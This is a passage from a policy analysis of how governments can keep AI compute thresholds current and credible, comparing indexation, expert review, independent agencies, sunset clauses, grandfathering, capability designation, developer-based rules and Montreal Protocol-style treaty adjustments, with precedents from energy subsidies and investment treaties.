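Spain announced its withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty in April 2024, and the EU did the same that June. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 more years. A Japanese company that built a Spanish solar plant in 2020 can therefore bring a claim into the 2040s, while a plant built there now has no protection under the treaty.

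The 20-year clause helps EU investors less. In June 2024 the EU and member states declared that the treaty's arbitration clause had never applied to disputes between an EU investor and another EU country. In their view, the 20-year clause therefore had no right to arbitration to preserve. A treaty can hold a government to its promises after it changes its mind, but courts can undo that protection if they decide the government never had the power to make the promise.

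### Britain's solar tariff case

British investors got an answer sooner. On 31 October 2011, the government proposed cutting the tariff for small solar installations from 43.3 pence per kilowatt-hour to 21 pence. The lower rate would apply from April 2012 to panels installed on or after 12 December, which was before the public consultation closed. A household that installed panels in January would have received the higher rate for only a few months of its 25-year entitlement.

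Friends of the Earth and two solar companies sued. The High Court ruled against the government in December, and the Court of Appeal agreed in January 2012. Parliament had let ministers change the tariff, but not reduce it for installations that had already qualified. The government could still lower it for later installations, and did so from 3 March.

Solar companies then sued for damages because the proposal had made customers cancel orders. In 2014 the High Court ruled that the companies' signed contracts counted as possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the government had interfered with them without justification. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2015. The companies could not claim for contracts they had only hoped to win.

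Spain's courts allowed cuts that reached much further back, so the outcome depended more on what each country's law let ministers do than on how unfair the change was. Even after the British ruling, Parliament could still have cut the tariff by passing a new law.

### Contracts for difference

Since 2014 Britain has supported most large renewable projects through contracts for difference. The generator signs a private-law contract with a government-owned company, usually for 15 years, or up to 20 in the latest round. The contract sets a guaranteed price per megawatt-hour, called the strike price. If the strike price is £80 and electricity sells for £60, the company pays the generator the £20 difference. If electricity sells for £100, the generator pays back £20.

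The strike price rises each year with consumer prices. The government could change the inflation index for the Renewables Obligation in 2026 because legislation, not a contract, sets that scheme's terms. It couldn't simply do the same to a signed contract for difference. Parliament could pass a law to override the contracts, but it would have to do so openly, and generators could sue for interference with their property.

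The contracts also set out who pays when the law changes. A generator can claim compensation for some unforeseeable changes, such as a law that singles out its project or its type of technology. It bears ordinary business risks itself, such as a higher tax on all companies' profits. The government can therefore keep changing general policy, while investors know which risks they bear.

Enforceable terms can also benefit the investor at the public's expense. When electricity prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, several wind farms used flexible start dates in their contracts to delay the guaranteed price and sell at the higher market price. This did not breach the contracts, but consumers lost the repayments they would have received.

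### What these tools could protect in AI

A contract for difference could protect a data centre from a drop in the price of renting chips. Suppose the government guarantees an operator $3 per chip-hour. If the market price is $2.50, the government pays the operator 50 cents. If a shortage raises the price to $4, the operator pays back $1. But if newer chips push the price of the same work down to $1.50, the government has to pay $1.50 to support equipment that is going out of date. Such a contract should therefore last only about as long as the chips do.

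Contracts help less when a company can't afford to enforce them. Intel had a grant agreement but was short of cash when the Commerce Department asked for its shares. A contract that pays out in frequent instalments leaves the company with less to lose by refusing new terms.

Treaties would protect fewer AI companies than renewable-energy investors. The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so it might protect a power plant but probably not the data centre next to it. EU countries have also ended their investment treaties with each other. The owner of a Malaysian data centre normally could not bring a treaty claim over American export rules, because investment treaties generally protect only investments in the country that made the rule.

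### Who can sue when a safety rule changes

All these tools depend on someone having a right to payment or property. If California raised its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, some developers would save money. The public might face more risk, but nobody could show a court a broken contract or a missing payment. Campaign groups can sometimes challenge a rule change, as Friends of the Earth did in the solar case. But the judges there asked whether ministers had the legal power to make the change, and a legislature nearly always has the power to weaken its own law.

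A government could put safety conditions in its subsidy contracts, but it could also waive them, just as the Commerce Department dropped Intel's milestones. A contract could instead let an outside body, such as an independent safety institute, enforce the conditions. The institute would need the right to a court order that stopped the work or required a test, because it would have no financial loss of its own to claim.

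The same tools can make it expensive to tighten a rule. Suppose 40 data centres each have a clause protecting them from changes in the law, and a new security rule costs each one $25 million. The government would owe them $1 billion, and might keep the weaker rule to avoid paying.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants, and the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion to settle all their disputes. Germany's own Constitutional Court had also ruled that the government owed compensation, so the pressure to settle didn't come from arbitration alone.

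Investors don't always win such cases. In 2016 a tribunal rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris over Uruguay's health warnings and packaging rules, largely because governments may regulate to protect public health. But Uruguay had spent six years defending rules it was entitled to make, and another small country might give in sooner.

A subsidy contract can reduce this problem if the government promises not to cut the agreed price and the operator accepts the cost of any safety rule that applies to all similar data centres. The operator would still have a claim if the government used a safety rule to single it out or to recover the subsidy. The operator would charge more for accepting the risk of stricter rules, but the government would know that price before signing.

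## Which revision procedures can keep a compute threshold both current and credible?

No single procedure keeps a compute threshold both current and credible. A formula can raise the threshold as training runs grow, but it then exempts increasingly capable models. Experts can correct for this, though a government may ignore their advice unless the law sets a deadline or lets someone else act. Governments have used most of these procedures for other purposes, such as controlling inflation and protecting the ozone layer, so much of the evidence comes from outside AI.

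### Automatic indexation

Under automatic indexation, the law contains a formula instead of a fixed number. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would start each quarter by dividing the compute of the largest training run to date by ten. Any model trained that quarter with at least the resulting amount of compute would have to meet the requirements. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer then completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the next quarter's threshold is 2 × 10^26.

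The choice of divisor determines the regulator's workload. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts to 2028, a threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, one at a tenth would cover about 15, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

Indexation keeps a threshold from falling behind the frontier when nobody updates it. It also gives companies fewer chances to lobby, because nobody has to vote on each new number. American merger law has worked this way since 2005. Companies must report deals above a certain size to the government, and that size rises each year with gross national product. By 2025 it had risen from $50 million to about $126 million without Congress having to act.

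But a single developer can change the size of the largest training run, which no company can do to gross national product. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that leading developers could choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. Other developers would also find it harder to plan. A formula based on the trend across many frontier models would be less sensitive to one company's announcement.

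A more serious weakness is that the formula takes no account of better algorithms. Let M be the compute of today's largest run, g the yearly growth of the largest runs and a the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. After t years, a model just below the threshold is as capable as one that would take this much compute with today's methods:

(M / 10) · (a · g)^t

With g = 5 and a = 3, this reaches M after about ten months, when developers could match today's most capable model without crossing the threshold. If a is 10, they could do so after seven months. The real delay is probably longer because some new methods help small runs less than large ones.

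Raising the threshold by formula poses little risk if tests have shown today's best models to be harmless. But if tests have found one that could help someone make a biological weapon, the formula will soon let other developers reproduce that ability without any oversight. Keeping the original model under the rules doesn't prevent this, because the new models would be exempt. A legislature could let the regulator suspend the formula when tests find a dangerous capability.

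### Scheduled expert review

Erben and colleagues suggest that the enforcing authority and outside experts review the EU threshold twice a year. The reviewers would consider how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. The aim would be to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

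The largest training runs roughly double in size every six months, so each review would have to anticipate how large they will be by the end of the period it covers. Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators publish a projected range for later thresholds. A training run typically takes two to six months, and a developer needs to know before starting whether the finished model will be covered.

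A review can account for better algorithms, which Kumar and Manning's formula can't, but it is less effective when a government would rather not decide. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, and the Joint Research Centre published its study in October. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

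The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, and the AI Act sets no date by which it must accept or reject such a recommendation. Expert advice on a threshold also becomes outdated. If 10^26 was the right threshold in October 2025 and frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, the equivalent in December 2026 would be about 6.5 × 10^26.

Developers can also exploit a review timetable by scheduling a training run to suit the next change or disclosing results just before the experts meet. The experts may lack good figures, too. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007.

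Reviewing a compute threshold won't help if the law measures the wrong thing. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected people to copy music with digital tape recorders, so it required manufacturers to include royalties in the price of such equipment. The law's definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court ruled that the law didn't apply because the device copied its music from a computer, so changing the royalty rate would have made no difference.

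A threshold on training compute could fail in the same way if developers came to rely mainly on running models for longer. LawAI recommends frequent reviews and a clear statement of purpose in the law. Reviewers who know the purpose can judge whether training compute is still the right measure, as well as whether the threshold is set at the right level.

### An agency with a fixed objective

Erben and colleagues suggest twice-yearly reviews but lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, which could build up expertise and react quickly to a breakthrough. A government can go further and let this body set the threshold itself, according to an objective written into law. The law might require the threshold to keep covering the 15 most capable models, for example, and ministers could not overrule the body's figure.

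The theory behind this comes from monetary policy. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff considered a government that is tempted to raise inflation to boost employment. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises and employment doesn't. Rogoff's remedy was to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. In a simple version of the model:

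Average inflation = k / w

Share of an economic shock that the banker offsets = 1 / (1 + w)

Here k is how far above normal the government wants output to be, and w is the weight the banker puts on inflation. If k = 2, raising w from 1 to 4 lowers average inflation from 2% to 0.5%, but the banker then offsets only a fifth of each shock instead of half. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker cares more about inflation than the public does, but does not ignore everything else.

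Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash applied similar reasoning to climate change in *Credible Carbon Policy* (2003). A government may promise a high carbon price to encourage companies to build low-carbon power plants, then lower it once the plants are built to make energy cheaper. Helm, Hepburn and Mash proposed giving control of carbon policy to an independent agency with a fixed objective. The same argument applies to AI safety rules that take years to prepare for, such as requirements for stronger security at data centres.

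Some evidence suggests that delegation works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no obvious loss of growth. But voters' dislike of inflation may explain both the banks' independence and the low inflation. Britain adopted a weaker form of delegation for carbon in 2008, when Parliament created a Climate Change Committee to recommend limits on emissions. Governments set the first six limits at the recommended levels. They did less well at carrying them out, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that their plans for meeting the limits were unlawful.

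An AI agency would be harder to hold to its objective than a central bank because catastrophic risk, unlike inflation, can't be reliably measured every month. The objective would have to be something measurable, such as the number of leading models covered, and the agency could achieve it while missing a dangerous smaller model. The agency would also need skilled staff. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for starting early because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, while a regulatory system is hard to change once it exists.

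A legislature can still rewrite the agency's objective or abolish the agency, so delegation protects a threshold better against pressure from individual companies than against a new majority that opposes the whole law.

### Notice and reasons

A law can require the government to announce a change in advance and publish the evidence for it. This is meant to stop officials from quietly loosening a rule for a favoured company. The 1998 US law on computer exports imposed such a duty, but GAO found the government's reasons inadequate, and nobody had the power to reject them.

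A similar duty worked better for car safety because companies and campaigners could go to court. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation because the federal safety agency hadn't justified it properly. For example, it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new requirement the following year.

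American export controls lack this protection because the 2018 law that authorizes them exempts them from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. A legislature usually doesn't have to give reasons for changing a threshold in its own statute. In both cases, a duty to explain the change would mostly help journalists and opponents.

Long notice also makes a threshold less current, because the largest training run may double in size during a six-month notice period. Notice is most useful before a government lowers a threshold, because developers may already be training models that will come under the rules. Two to six months would let most of these developers finish or adjust. Developers need less warning before a government raises a threshold, but published reasons matter more, because lobbyists are likely to have asked for the increase.

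### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The draft federal AI bill of June 2026 would have ended some of its provisions after three years. Such deadlines are meant to keep outdated thresholds from staying in place just because legislators have more urgent things to do.

American export controls show how a government can let such a deadline pass without promptly reviewing the rules or ending them. The law that authorised the controls expired in 1994 and, after a brief renewal, again in 2001. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

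Sunset clauses have done more damage to subsidies. Congress let the tax credit for wind power expire in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and renewed it within months each time. According to industry figures, new wind capacity fell by 73% to 93% in the year after each expiry. Developers had hurried to finish before the deadline and then waited to see whether the credit would return.

The main risk for a safety rule is that opponents only have to prevent a vote. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the threshold expire while developers' duties continue. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations could last until 2029 and then change to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, unless legislators chose another number. The law would then have a reasonably current threshold even if they did nothing.

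### Grandfathering

Grandfathering protects companies that relied on the old terms. If a legislature lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, it can apply the new duties only to models that developers start training after the change. Germany's solar tariffs are good evidence that grandfathering can preserve trust.

The EU has temporarily exempted general-purpose models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, which gives them time to adapt without leaving older models outside the rules for good.

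Permanent exemptions encourage people to keep old equipment. In the 1970s, the United States set strict pollution standards for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found in 1993 that such rules had led utilities to keep old plants running longer.

An AI developer could do something similar by improving an exempt model instead of training a new one. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is exempt from a new threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If its developer added 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning each year, the model might be far more capable after three years but still exempt. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The law could end the exemption once later training exceeds a third of the original compute, a figure the Commission already uses for companies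 that modify other companies' models. The model in this example would then lose its exemption after two years.

Some duties don't need grandfathering. Redesigning a finished model is expensive, but reporting a serious incident costs little, no matter when the developer trained the model.

### Designation by capability

Erben and colleagues argue that the EU's compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. They would rather use tools like designation than lower the threshold when smaller models catch up with older frontier models, since a lower threshold could bring in many harmless older models.

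Designation helps guard against an outdated threshold, but there is little experience to judge it by. The Commission does have ways to learn about models. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises it, and by October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, Arab 48 reports.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise two problems with rules that depend on dangerous capabilities. These capabilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Developers also have a reason not to look for them if finding one brings new duties. Both are stronger objections to replacing a compute threshold with a capability test than to adding the test as a backstop, because developers above the threshold have to test their models anyway.

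Companies whose models fall below the threshold still have an incentive not to test them, so somebody else has to. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would help find companies that underreport compute and companies that have discovered much better methods. It would miss models that a company uses only internally, since outsiders can't test them.

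### Rules based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop using the model as the main test for deciding whom the rules cover. One test they suggest would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would then apply to the company's activities as a whole.

They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It did better than many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would cover it without anyone having to count operations. Regulators also wouldn't need to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data, which states with the same compute threshold might decide differently.

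A rule that applies to developers rather than individual models can cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or many small models working together could be more dangerous than a single large one. The rule could require the company to report on new capabilities at regular intervals, so that nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

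One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that few firms could plausibly be at the frontier, so evasion would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules for the largest companies to remain necessary in that case, but admit they don't know how best to regulate the rest.

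Spending thresholds also go out of date, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need fewer changes than compute thresholds. If each year a dollar buys 49% more computing and algorithms become three times as efficient, the same budget achieves about 4.5 times as much after one year and about 90 times as much after three. A company that stays just below the limit could eventually train models more dangerous than those the legislature had in mind.

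A threshold based on company size is no harder to loosen. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after lobbying by medium-sized banks, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers but also found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed.

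A developer-based rule may work best alongside a compute threshold, but it can serve as a backstop only if it covers developers the threshold misses. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties but can't cover a rich company whose models fall below 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover any developer that either trains a model above 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. The largest companies would then still be covered if the compute threshold became outdated.

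### Two speeds in the Montreal Protocol

A treaty is usually harder to revise than a law because each country has to agree to new obligations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly avoids this problem. Governments can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the treaty's lists through a procedure called an adjustment. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of the countries voting can approve the adjustment, as long as it has majority support among both developing and developed countries. It binds every member six months after official notification, without further ratification.

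Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, and the amendment took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it by then.

The quick procedure has worked. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so governments have regular evidence to act on. Falling costs also helped, because manufacturers found substitutes faster than many had expected.

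The 1967 Outer Space Treaty had no comparable procedure. It banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full orbit. LawAI notes that the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979.

A compute treaty could use adjustments to change its threshold and amendments to change what it measures. But countries may hesitate to join if others can outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. National courts can also limit the legal effect of a treaty body's decisions. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that later decisions on exemptions under the Montreal Protocol were not enforceable as US law.

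### Falling limits in proposed compute treaties

Recent proposals would ban large training runs outright. Barnett describes an agreement under which countries prohibit training above a set amount of compute and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Countries would have to lower such a limit if better algorithms made it possible to train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows.

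*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the compute limit. The panel could base each revision on a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the limit would fall. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and a score that used to take that much compute now takes 4 × 10^23. The panel would lower the limit to 4 × 10^23, or to 2 × 10^23 if it wanted a twofold safety margin. The paper recommends a substantial margin because the tests are imprecise, but it does not specify which tests to use.

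The Montreal Protocol's timetable might be too slow for a compute threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than two thirds in six months. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's delegated acts as a faster model, but the Commission has not used its power to amend its threshold, so a faster procedure doesn't guarantee that a threshold will be revised quickly.

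Lowering the limit also stops working eventually. Barnett says limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a dangerous model needed only one consumer chip. A consumer graphics chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second can do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today and better algorithms cut that requirement tenfold each year, then in about two and a half years one such chip could train an equivalent model with a year of running time. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it would take a little over five years to reach that point. Both estimates could be too short, because small training runs may not benefit that much from better methods and a single chip may not have enough memory.

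Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that makes AI training more efficient. Inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly, and countries would need some way to check for secret government programmes. Research into algorithms would make a compute limit harder to enforce, whereas under the ozone treaty, research into substitutes made it cheaper for countries to stop using CFCs.

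### Matching procedures to dangers

The table compares how well the devices protect against three dangers. Obsolescence means the threshold no longer serves its purpose. Pressure to loosen comes from companies or politicians who want weaker rules. Opportunistic cuts happen when a government goes back on its promises after a company has invested, and they mainly affect subsidies with terms linked to compute. Judgements marked "evidence" rest on experience, usually outside AI, and those marked "argument" rest on theory or proposals.

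| Device | Obsolescence | Pressure to loosen | Opportunistic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexation | Follows the frontier but misses better algorithms (argument) | Helps if no company controls the index (evidence: merger reporting) | Helps if the formula affects only new projects (evidence: German solar tariffs) |
| Scheduled expert review | Helps only if someone acts on the advice (evidence: EU threshold) | Limited help (argument) | Little help (argument) |
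| Agency with a fixed objective | Helps if the objective is measurable (argument) | Helps (evidence: central banks) | Helps (argument: carbon policy) |
| Notice and reasons | Slows updates (evidence: 1998 export law) | Helps if a court can reject the reasons (evidence: airbag rule) | Gives companies time but no compensation (argument) |
| Sunset clause | Unreliable (evidence: US export law) | Makes it worse, since opponents need only block renewal (argument) | Makes subsidies less dependable (evidence: wind tax credit) |
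| Grandfathering | Makes it worse if permanent (evidence: power plants) | Little effect (argument) | Helps (evidence: German solar tariffs) |
| Designation by capability | Helps if someone finds the model (argument) | Limited, since officials can choose not to use it (argument) | No help (argument) |
| Developer-based rule | Helps if it is an alternative to the compute test (argument) | Little help (evidence: US bank supervision) | No help (argument) |
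| Treaty adjustments | Help (evidence: Montreal Protocol) | Help if one country can't loosen the limit alone (argument) | No help (argument) |
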